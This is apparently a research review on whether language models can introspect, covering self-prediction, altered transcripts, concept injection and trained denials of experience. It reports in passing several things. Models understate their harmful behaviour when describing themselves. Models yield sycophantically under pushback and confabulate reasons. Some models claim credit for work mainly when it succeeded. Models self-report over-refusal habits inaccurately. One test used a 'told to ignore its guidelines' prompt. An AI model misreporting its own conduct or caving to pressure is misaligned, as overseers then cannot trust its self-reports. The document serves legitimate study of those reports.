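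The researchers asked each model to predict properties of the answer it would give if it received a particular prompt, such as what the second character would be, whether the answer would be an even number, or whether it would favour the wealth-seeking option. If they had asked for the answer itself, the model could have ignored the "if" and simply responded to the prompt. The models had to reply without a chain of thought.

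Without fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of prompts. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. To create each observer, they fine-tuned a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

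| Model predicted | What was predicted | Self | Observer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Properties of short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | +16.7 |
| GPT-4o | Properties of short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) | +12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Whether hints or pushback would sway it | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) | −2.0 |

Together, the first two rows show that Llama beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama but not at predicting GPT-4o, which suggests that Llama didn't win only because it was the better predictor. More data would probably not have helped GPT-4o match Llama, since its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

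The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely they were to give each answer. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On a task like this, Llama's predictions about itself differed from the true frequencies by 8.7 points on average, compared with 21.3 for cross-prediction. The training examples recorded only the most likely answer, so Llama could not have copied the frequencies from them.

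Binder and colleagues also tested grounding, meaning whether a model's self-reports change when its behaviour does. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. This training included no questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The self-predictions had therefore shifted towards the new behaviour, though most were still wrong.

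The models succeeded only on short answers. They could not usefully predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a reply. The training also did not consistently improve their scores on other tests of self-knowledge. Developers can find the second letter of a model's answer by running the prompt. The observer was slightly better than the model itself at predicting whether the model would give way under pressure, which is closer to what developers want to know.

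### Is the advantage only similarity?

A model might predict itself better than another model does only because it resembles itself more. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argued that Binder and colleagues had not controlled for this similarity. A model nearly identical to Llama might predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself.

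One study tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the researchers calculated the model's direct preference as log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence), where P is the probability the model gave the sentence. They measured its stated preference by asking which sentence was better and comparing how strongly it leaned towards each reply. If models have privileged access, a model's stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match another model's, even after allowing for how similar the two models are.

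Song and colleagues found no such "same model effect". They found none in a second experiment either, in which models chose between two possible next words in texts ranging from Wikipedia articles to random strings of words.

But this control could hide real introspection. Suppose a model reported its own preferences perfectly, and those preferences correlated at 0.8 with a second model's. Its reports would then also correlate at 0.8 with the second model's preferences. Similarity between the models would account for all the results, leaving no same-model effect.

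The size of the correlations is better evidence against introspection. If a model reported its preferences perfectly, its stated and direct preferences would correlate at 1. In the grammar experiment no correlation exceeded 0.25, even when both measures came from the same model, so the reports were poor however the models produced them. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might do better. Their result is consistent with Binder's, because Binder's models also did badly before training.

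Lindsey concludes from both studies that models predict themselves better than others because each has access to its own learned concepts. He does not think this shows that a model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

### An advantage without special training

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find an advantage in models with no training in self-prediction. Their test, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks, and again allows no chain of thought when the model answers:

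- The model predicts a particular word, up to the tenth, of an answer it has not yet written.
- It predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length.
- It sees one of its own answers and picks which of five wordings of a question produced it.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

Overall, models scored higher at predicting themselves than other models did at predicting them, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). It is less clear how good the other models were, because Naphade and colleagues say in one place that they compared each model with the average of all the others, and in another that they compared it with the best-scoring ones. Beating an average that includes weak predictors is much easier than beating the best predictor.

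Two copies of a model can also succeed at some of the tasks because they are similar. They share the same word associations, so one can guess from the other's clues without either using self-knowledge.

The dilemma task has a different problem. When GPT-5.2 predicted what it would choose after reasoning, its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues found that asking another model, Qwen3-32B, for a prediction on the same task made it spread its attention over more of the text. They conjecture that this leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, GPT-5.2's better predictions may have come from such an analysis rather than from any knowledge of itself.

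### Predicting labels taken from activations

A model can try to predict measurements of its own activations instead of its behaviour. In an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model read short descriptions of actions, some of them immoral, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. For each description, the researchers calculated a number from the model's activations and labelled it high or low. They then showed the model some labelled descriptions and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence of introspection.

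Singh and colleagues showed that the model could have done this without any access to its activations. If the high numbers mostly went with wrong actions, it could have learned that pattern from the examples. To test this, they randomly shuffled the moral labels used to set up the measurement, so that the new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer followed the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label.

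Ji-An's team had also derived labels from the directions in which the activations varied most, without using moral judgements. To predict these labels, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input before the model's layers had processed it, and the classifier matched or beat the model.

An experiment on conflicting beliefs gave a similar result. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France receives evidence that the capital is Rome, then predicts which of three levels describes how strongly its activations favour each answer. For the answer learned beforehand, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers given only the two names, "France" and "Rome", scored 50% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The classifiers may have relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

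These controls remove the reason for thinking that the original successes required models to have access to their own activations, which is all Singh and colleagues claim. They do not prove that the models lacked such access, because a measurement based on shuffled labels may be hard to learn from a few examples even for a system that can read its own activations.

### Newer results point both ways

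*Strangers to Themselves* compared how well twelve models and several kinds of outside observer could predict the models' behavior. Each model predicted how often it would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pushback, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates. The average correlation was only 0.24, even when the models saw the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when the same models answered about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when the prediction for each model was the average of the other models' self-predictions. A model given its own past results reached 0.19, while a separate model given the same results reached 0.28.

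A tie would mean little if all the models behaved alike, so the researchers estimated how much of the predictable variation was specific to each model. The share was about 4% for a test of capability, where the same subjects were hard for the models, but up to 97% for tests of how agents follow policies. Self-knowledge could therefore have helped in the agent tests. But each model saw only the opening situation and had to predict a long interaction, which may be too hard even with good self-knowledge.

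Two other studies mostly favour the outsider. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found that a stronger Qwen model could beat Llama at explaining Llama's behaviour, though another pair of models showed an own-model advantage on one task. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt, such as renaming a function's parameters, would change their behaviour. The models improved substantially, but Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that the improvement came from introspection or privileged access.

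By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that observers predicted a model's behaviour better from its own explanations than from another model's, even when the other model was stronger. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model trained to explain itself did so better than another model trained to explain it.

*Strangers to Themselves* suggests one reason why results differ. When a model answers a single prompt, its activations must at some point represent the answer, and it can be trained to read off a property of that answer. But its activations in any one conversation don't represent how often it gives way across hundreds of them. This explanation fits Binder's success with questions about an answer's second letter and the poor results for general tendencies. It doesn't explain every disagreement, because some of the studies whose results favour outsiders also asked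 about single answers.

### How much should introspection require?

Researchers also disagree about whether a model must know itself better than an outsider does for its self-report to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan think it need not, so they count Gemini's estimate of its own temperature as introspection. In their defence, some philosophers hold that people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's. Gemini was only partly successful, though, because at a high temperature it denied having a temperature setting.

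Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can then say correctly whether she has a fever, and her temperature caused the reading, but she has not introspected. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that uses no more computation and is available to a third party without special knowledge.

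They also repeated the temperature test on four newer models and found that the models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it. But no model beat chance in that comparison, so it shows that the reports were inaccurate and is only weak evidence about whether a model has better access to its own temperature than other models do.

Without the limit on computation, no model would have privileged access to anything, because an outsider with a complete copy of the model could calculate anything it does. But the limit also means that a model could stop counting as introspective because someone invented a way to read its activations with less computation, even though nothing in the model had changed. That is odd if introspection is a capacity of the model. The limit makes more sense as a guide for a developer deciding whether to ask the model or use another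 method.

Singh and colleagues require more than an advantage over outsiders. The model must also represent its own state *as* a state, as in their example of the tampering alert, and they apply the same requirement to experiments that inject concepts. They compare this to computer programs. Every program uses the values in its memory, but some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every layer of a language model uses activations, so a correct answer alone can't show that the model also represents those activations as states. They offer no direct test, but suggest looking for an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge.

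A developer may not need to settle this, because accurate, grounded reports are useful whether or not the model has a representation of that kind. Whether it has one matters more when the developer wants to rely on reports in untested situations, where a simple alarm may fail.

### What a win or a loss leaves open

A model can predict its own behavior better than any observer by simulating itself. Binder and colleagues suggest that their models succeeded this way. If a model is asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might first work out internally that it would say "Fuji", then report the "u". This would also explain why the models failed on long answers, which a model probably can't write out internally before it replies.

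Self-simulation gives a model information that an ordinary outsider lacks, so it counts as privileged access. But the model learns only what it would do, not why. A shopper who imagined the table of stockings vividly enough might correctly predict that she would choose the rightmost pair, yet mistakenly attribute that choice to the knit.

A model's reports about itself may depend on the states they describe even if an outside observer is more accurate. For example, a model might be right about itself 80% of the time, while an observer who has studied thousands of its answers is right 85% of the time. This gap means only that the developer would get more accurate answers from the observer.

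Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Masked by Consensus* that a model can have private information about whether it will answer correctly even when an outside predictor does equally well overall. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly, and compared them with classifiers that used another model's activations. On the full sets of questions, the model's own activations gave little or no consistent advantage. But on about 80% of the factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, so signs that one would succeed were also signs that the other would.

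On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, Ashuach and colleagues found that the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. Selecting these questions puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any signal about its own success now predicts the opposite of the other model's result. This disadvantage can't fully explain the gap on factual questions, since it produced no gap in mathematics. But the finding concerns information in the activations, which a model may have without being able to report it.

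A forum post from 2026 proposes extending the comparison over time. A model with memory that lasts between conversations would predict its behaviour in a later one, such as whether it will hold or revise an opinion when pressed. Observers would make the same predictions from its past transcripts, which would cover more of its history than the model itself retains. The post suggests that research on introspection in models no longer uses outside observers, as Nisbett and Wilson did. That may be true of the forum discussions it surveyed, but Binder and colleagues used them as a control in 2024, and many studies have done so since. The delay is the more useful part of the proposal, because it would test lasting dispositions instead of the next few words. The experimenters would have to use the same version of the model throughout and keep it from seeing its earlier predictions, since it could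 make them come true by acting on them. The experiment had not yet been run when the post was written.

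## How wording, training and altered transcripts change a model's account of itself

Schwitzgebel may have changed Melanie's answer by asking whether the glow in her head lay inside or outside her field of vision, and nobody could go back and interview her again without that question. With a language model, an experimenter can return to the same point as often as she likes and change only the wording. The safeguards of a DES interview (a random beep and neutral questions about a single moment) could therefore be stricter in some ways for a model than for a person.

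### What a beep could be for a model

A model produces text one token at a time, so the nearest thing to a moment is a token. An experimenter could give the model an ordinary task, have a program pick a token at random, stop the model there and save its state. Saving the state mostly means keeping the text so far, because the same text run through the same weights produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. If she had altered the activations, she would need to save the altered ones too. She could then start any number of identical copies from the saved state, ask each copy one question and discard the copy.

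Hurlburt and Heavey list 13 ways in which a beeper reduces the risks of introspection. Choosing a token at random offers at least one of the same protections, since nobody can pick a moment that suits a theory. Interviewing copies of the stopped model also lets the experimenter measure the effect of wording. Suppose she asks 500 copies "Were you considering one answer or several?" and another 500 "Were you considering several answers or one?" If 80% of the first group answer "several" but only 30% of the second do, the order of the options has changed the result by 50 points, and neither figure is good evidence of what the model was considering when it stopped. She could also ask deliberately leading questions in both directions to measure their effect. No copy's answer is affected by forgetting the moment before the interview, or by hints in earlier questions about what the experimenter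 hopes to hear.

The model computes its answer only when it processes the question, and it can draw on the visible text as well as on activations from before the beep. A model halfway through a proof can report that it was working on a proof just by rereading the text, and so could any other model. One remedy is to show the text to a different model and ask what the first was doing. Another is to remove the text. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers alter a model's processing during a task and later ask the model about it, in one version after removing the task and the model's output. But a model's record of its earlier processing is normally attached to the tokens it was processing, so deleting them may also delete whatever there was to report.

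A thousand copies of a model don't provide a thousand independent reports, because they share every mistaken belief that training gave them. Participants in Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES) are supposed to lose such presuppositions over several days of interviews. Copies that the experimenter discards have no chance to do this, and fine-tuning them to give better reports might only teach them the answers the experimenter expects.

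This method is a proposal. No published study seems to have combined random stopping, identical copies and open questions about the moment, though some have used parts of it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes stopping models partway through a chain of thought, inserting new text and letting them continue, but it scores their final answers rather than any self-report. The most similar experiment is in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026). The researchers generated 40 conversations of ten turns each, cut each one off after every turn, and asked a separate copy to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. No copy saw an earlier rating. Before adding the question, the researchers measured how far the activations leaned towards "happy" rather than "sad".

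The model's most likely digit hardly ever changed, so Martorell and Bianchi averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. A 60% chance of "7" and a 40% chance of "8" counted as 7.4. In a small Llama model, these averages had correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the measured states. A cheerful conversation could raise both the average rating and the measured state, but the ratings also shifted when the researchers changed the activations and replayed the same text, so the text alone can't explain the ratings. Most of the information was in the probabilities, so a user would have learned little from the written ratings. The experiment asked only for numbers, and only at the ends of turns, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can describe an arbitrary moment in its own words.

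### The favourite-animal test

Reordering questions in fresh conversations requires no access to a model's internals. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini for their favourite animal, ten times each. They chose the octopus 37 times out of 40. He then started 12 new conversations by asking for their *second*-favourite animal, and they chose the octopus 11 times. When he then asked for their favourite, they usually named a crow or raven.

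In the ten conversations where the octopus had come second and another animal first, he asked whether the model would have chosen the octopus if he had begun by asking for its favourite. The models always answered no or probably not. ChatGPT and Grok put the chance at or near 0%, and no model's estimate went above 30%. Yet even Gemini, the least consistent of the four, had chosen the octopus in seven of its ten original conversations.

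The sample is small, and the octopus is less dominant elsewhere. In Sean Harrington's *AI loves octopuses*, 37% of 2,486 answers from 22 models were "octopus". But the models' estimates were so far off that a larger sample would probably still show them to be wrong. The visible text probably explains the mistake. Once a model has put the octopus second, it has to name something else first, and its later answers fit what is already written. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran et al., 2025) reports a related tendency for models to stick to an earlier answer more often when they could see it.

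Schwitzgebel considers a defence based on David Chalmers's suggestion that "you" in a chat refers to the conversation itself. On this view, asking for a second favourite might create a speaker who really does prefer crows. Schwitzgebel replies that such a speaker, if accurate, should have said that it would not have existed if he had asked a different question first.

A developer who wants to know what a model would have said given a different prompt can ask a fresh copy. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers let models do this themselves. A model deciding a case could give a copy of itself the same case without details such as race and gender, and it mostly accepted the copy's decision. The copy's answer shows what the model would decide without those details, so the model doesn't need to introspect.

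Changing the form of a question can also make self-reports somewhat more accurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models understated their harmful behaviour when asked to describe it directly, and the correlation between their descriptions and their actual behaviour was only 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.22 when researchers asked them to choose between two situations instead, perhaps because the models no longer had to say how often they behaved harmfully. But asking about AI assistants in general also removed most of the understatement, so the models may have answered the better-worded questions using general knowledge about assistants rather than knowledge of themselves.

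### Prompts that raise reports of experience

Whether models are conscious is a separate question, but what they say about it depends heavily on the preceding text. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) varied only the opening of each conversation and always ended by asking, "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?" The main version told the model to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. The controls asked for a history of Rome or for ideas about consciousness, or had no opening.

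After the instruction to focus, five of the seven models reported an experience in all 50 trials, and the other two did in 96% and 66%. In the control conditions, six of the seven almost never did. Claude 4 Opus was the exception. It reported an experience in every trial with no opening and in 82% after the opening about the history of Rome, but in only 22% after the request for ideas about consciousness. Berg and colleagues suggest that explicitly mentioning consciousness triggers the disclaimer Claude 4 Opus learned in training.

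The instruction never mentions consciousness, and the results after the request for ideas about consciousness show that raising the topic is not enough to produce reports of experience. However, the instruction resembles guidance for meditation, and models were presumably trained on many descriptions of what meditators notice, so they may have continued in that style. The reports also vary when the same question is repeated, which is some further reason for caution. In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) asked Gemini each of 12 questions 30 times in separate conversations and scored how much the central claim varied, with 0 meaning no variation. Reports of experience after self-referential prompts scored 0.34, answers to unresolved philosophical questions 0.19, and answers to questions with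 a known answer 0.11. Repeated runs diverge as soon as their wording differs, so the reports could in principle describe different states, but the simpler explanation is that nothing determined the answer.

In a Llama model, Berg and colleagues also adjusted internal features that seemed to represent deception and role-play. The model claimed to be conscious almost every time when they turned these features down, and rarely when they turned them up. One interpretation is that the model is performing when it denies being conscious. Šekrst thinks it more likely that models reuse human self-descriptions without representing this as acting. If so, the features would not indicate whether the claim was true.

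### Where the denials come from

Šekrst traced the denials back to the training text of OLMo 2, a small model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. The phrase "as an AI language model" is very rare in web text, appearing about 0.28 times per billion tokens in the collection Šekrst used to approximate OLMo's pretraining data. In the example dialogues for fine-tuning, it appears 2,664 times per billion. Four trillion tokens of pretraining did not make the formula habitual, although Šekrst had expected the model to pick it up from the web. Given the words "As an AI language model, I don't have", the pretrained model gave "feelings" a probability of about 0.1% as the next word. Fine-tuning on 0.65 billion tokens of dialogue raised it to 25%.

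In the next stage, developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. This cut the rate at which it claimed an inner life when asked directly from 25% to 12%. The finished model's answers still varied with the wording of the prompt. It said no 23 times out of 25 when asked "Are you conscious?" When Šekrst demanded a single word without hedging, it said no 15 times and yes 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines, it said yes 19 times. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by the river and jogs through the park. Leaving out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak had one of the largest effects, reducing the share of replies in which the model called itself an AI from 34% to 5%.

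A model's trained denial that it has some inner state is no better evidence than a trained affirmation, even if developers trained the model to tell the truth. The people who chose between answers during training could see only the answers. If the model did have an inner state that made its denial false, nothing in this process would have detected it, and the model would have learned to deny it just as often. Training can likewise teach a model to affirm an inner state whether or not it has one. The same argument applies to a model trained to say that it has no goals of its own.

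It does not show that the denials are false, and it does not affect other reasons for doubting machine consciousness. A learned report can also still be informative. People learn to say "it hurts" from others, but researchers have separate evidence that the report depends on a state, since it changes with the strength of the stimulus. Šekrst found no comparable evidence for these models, but notes that training may explain the form of a sentence while some state still influences when the model produces it.

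The models were also very small, with between 410 million and 1.4 billion weights. Leading assistants are larger and receive much more post-training, so their answers might be steadier. Šekrst's results don't show whether they are, but the argument about what the people choosing between answers could see does not depend on model size.

### Telling a model it chose the other answer

In the choice-blindness experiments, people gave reasons for choosing photographs they had actually rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the method for fifteen models from eight providers. Each model judged 200 pairs of chatbot replies. In the first version, the model picked the better reply and gave reasons, then the experimenter thanked it for choosing the other reply and asked what made that one stronger. In a second version, the model's first answer contained only its choice. In a third, the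 experimenter named the choice correctly but pressed the model to reconsider.

| Experimenter's follow-up | How often models went along with it |
|---|---|
| Names the wrong choice; the model's reasons are visible | 1.5% or less in nine models, 4.1% to 33.0% in six |
| Names the wrong choice; only the bare choice is visible | Significantly more often in four models, less often in one |
| Names the right choice but calls the other reply much better | Median of 91.4% in thirteen models |

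DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, accepting 1.5% of the false attributions when its reasons were visible and 51.7% when they were not. Wu concludes that models detect the switch by matching text rather than by monitoring themselves. The design makes an explanation of this kind likely, since the model's choice stayed in the text in every version and the model could refer back to it. The fifty people who did a similar task had no such record, and they missed 91% of the switches.

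For the same reason, a model that accepted the false attribution had not necessarily lost track of its choice. DeepSeek-V3 first called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive" and then, after the switch, praised it as focused and clear. The model may have taken the question as a request to argue for the reply, as Swati did with her stockings in Bortolotti's example, although its answer looks like confabulation. Under pressure, these models readily gave way to the experimenter even when they had the facts right. None of the fifteen models is among the strongest now available, so the percentages may be out of date.

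In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model notices when its transcript has been altered. They collected everyday questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept those it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then wrote the opposite preference into its reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier turn, let it continue, and asked whether any of its text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed between 9% and 35% of these changes, depending on where they were, and never reported a change when there was none. More explicit warnings in the prompt brought its detection of altered reasoning up to 95%.

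Noticing the change was largely separate from resisting it. In 28% of trials where the altered text was an earlier reply, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the text as its own but still returned to its usual preference. It presumably worked out its preference again, which doesn't require remembering an earlier choice. Models were more likely to detect inserted text when its style was unfamiliar, but the style had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual answer.

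In a separate test on coding transcripts, hidden formatting tags unrelated to the model's processing revealed the source of some of the text, and removing them changed the results. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing nearly all the work it was shown, including most of its own successes. Wang and colleagues conclude that much of the models' apparent recognition of their own work rests on surface cues.

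### A word placed in a model's mouth

Text and surface cues could explain most of these detections, but they cannot fully explain a case Lindsey found. He showed Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally apologised and called the word an accident.

The model could have reached this verdict by rereading the sentence and seeing that "bread" didn't fit. To test whether it relied on more than the text, Lindsey repeated the experiment, injecting the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence, before the forced word. The text was identical, but Claude was less likely to deny having intended the word. Sometimes it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated concept did not have this effect, nor did injecting bread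 later, while the model was reading the question about its intention. The model could still copy out the original sentence at the injection strengths that produced the effect, so the injection had not simply replaced what it read. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

So the model's answer depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared, as well as on the text. The answer was therefore at least partly grounded, as this report uses the term, but it was also false, because Lindsey had chosen the word, not the model. A person who finds "bread" on his mind and hears himself say it might make the same mistake.

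It is less clear that those activations amount to an intention. The injection may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so the word fitted when the model went back to check. Lindsey accepts that there is a range of possibilities between recomputing an answer from the raw text and consulting a stored plan. Injection worked best slightly past the middle of the model's layers, earlier than in his test of whether models notice injected concepts, which suggests the two abilities use different mechanisms.

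### What a stable answer can show

If identical copies of a model give contradictory answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one answer is wrong about the state they shared before being asked. Rewording is therefore a good way to find inaccurate reports, but it is much less useful for identifying accurate ones, because a model reciting a memorised script would also answer consistently. Šekrst proposes a harder test, in which the answer must stay the same even when the question presupposes the opposite, but developers could train a model to pass that too.

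*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows that models' self-reports can be stable without being accurate. Contreras gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about habits such as refusing too much or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and repeated it 30 times. The answers formed five highly reliable scales. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' behaviour, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-reports. The main exception was wordiness, with a correlation of 0.40.

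Interrupting a model at random points to ask for a report could expose some memorised answers. A model that has memorised "I was considering several answers" will give that report at every token, including those where its next word was practically certain. The experimenter can calculate that certainty from the model's own probabilities and use it as a rough independent check on the reports. She would look for reports that stay the same when the question is reworded, differ between moments, and could not be matched by another model reading the same text.

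This method works only for states that come and go. If a model reports that it has no hidden goal, the report should be the same at every token whether it is true or memorised, so asking at more moments or in different words will not show which it is. Telling them apart requires giving a model such a goal and checking whether its answer changes.

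## Planting a known state in a model and asking about it

Experimenters such as Gazzaniga and Nisbett could control what people saw, but had to infer its effect on their minds. With a language model, an experimenter can add a state directly to the activations. She knows what she added, where and how strongly, so she can check the model's report against that record. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel had no such record for their subject Melanie. The model can't find the answer by rereading the conversation, because the text hasn't changed.

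### How an injection works

Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words. For "bread", he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer, just before the reply began. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words, which removes whatever all such requests have in common. The remainder is the *concept vector*. To inject it, he multiplied it by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at that layer while the model was doing something else:

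new activation = old activation + strength × concept vector

Suppose a layer had only three numbers per token, instead of the thousands in real models. If "bread" gives (5, 1, 3) and other words average (3, 1, 2), the vector for bread is (2, 0, 1). Injecting it at strength 2 turns an activation of (1, 4, 0) into (5, 4, 2). The later layers then process these numbers as if the model had computed them itself.

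The experimenter knows exactly which numbers she added, but she assumes that they represent "bread" in the model. The usual evidence for this assumption is that a strong enough injection makes the model start talking about bread.

Lindsey told the model in a prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. He injected nothing on control trials. On the other trials, he began the injection just before the question and continued it while the model answered.

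### One success in five

Lindsey tested nine Claude models and counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the thought from its own words. In one such reply, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence for no apparent reason, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

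Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the strength and layer that worked best. That layer was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. Lindsey picked the layer and strength after trying many, so the 20% may be slightly too high. Anthropic has since released much stronger models.

Weak injections often went undetected, while very strong ones took over the reply. Injecting "dust" strongly made the model describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the injected concept affected the wording of a denial, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even successful replies contained details that nobody could check, such as calling the thought "a gentle intrusion", and Lindsey suspects the models made many of these up.

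Asking whether the model detected a thought, and not just what the thought was about, guards against the problem in Lindsey's "love" example, where a model names a word only because it is inclined to say it. But a model might still claim a detection because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) told two open models that they would lose out if they mentioned any concept. The models still detected some injections and raised no false alarms.

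The explanation in the prompt matters a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies showed signs that the model had recognised the concept as something in its processing.

Injection might also make a model treat "bread" as a word it has read. To check this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models could do both at rates above chance. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a similar test for six models that also process images. A model passes only if it names the injected concept as something it thought, not something it saw in the picture.

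### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey's criteria combine noticing an injection with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) scored the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. At its best layer, Qwen3 235B claimed to detect an injection in 54% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. The best figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 32% and 13%. Neither model claimed to detect an injection on control trials, although there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

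When the models named a wrong concept, the most common one was "apple", which made up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the models could partly read the content of an injection, their wrong guesses would resemble the right answer. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

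Their scoring weakens this argument. They told the model that graded the replies to accept anything closely related to the injected concept, so "cold" would count as correct for "snow". Because near misses were marked correct, the remaining wrong guesses were bound to look unrelated. Even with such generous marking, the models were seldom right.

Three further experiments support their conclusion. They replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the concept word, so that the answer was already in the reply. Qwen then named the concept correctly up to 18 percentage points more often and detected the injection up to 11 points more often. They also stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but when the injection had been in one of the later layers, it mentioned the concept much less. Finally, they found that wrong guesses came about 12 words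 into a reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. These results fit a model that detects a disturbance at once, but names the right concept only if the continuing injection eventually causes the word to appear in its text.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people attach a plausible story to a real signal that something has happened.

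In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that a model can identify an injected concept. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model during the first exchange of a conversation, removed the injection, and then asked the model which of nine concepts it had been. With the most favourable prompt, the model's activations just before the final layers favoured the right answer 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection could make the word "death" more likely without the model recognising that it had been injected. Neither team has an experiment that settles this. For now, a model's claim that a concept was injected deserves more trust than its account of which concept it was.

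### An injected thought or a strange prompt?

In these experiments every trial is either normal or injected, so "something was injected" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials where only one of the two is true. In their "gaslight" condition, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but they did not change its activations.

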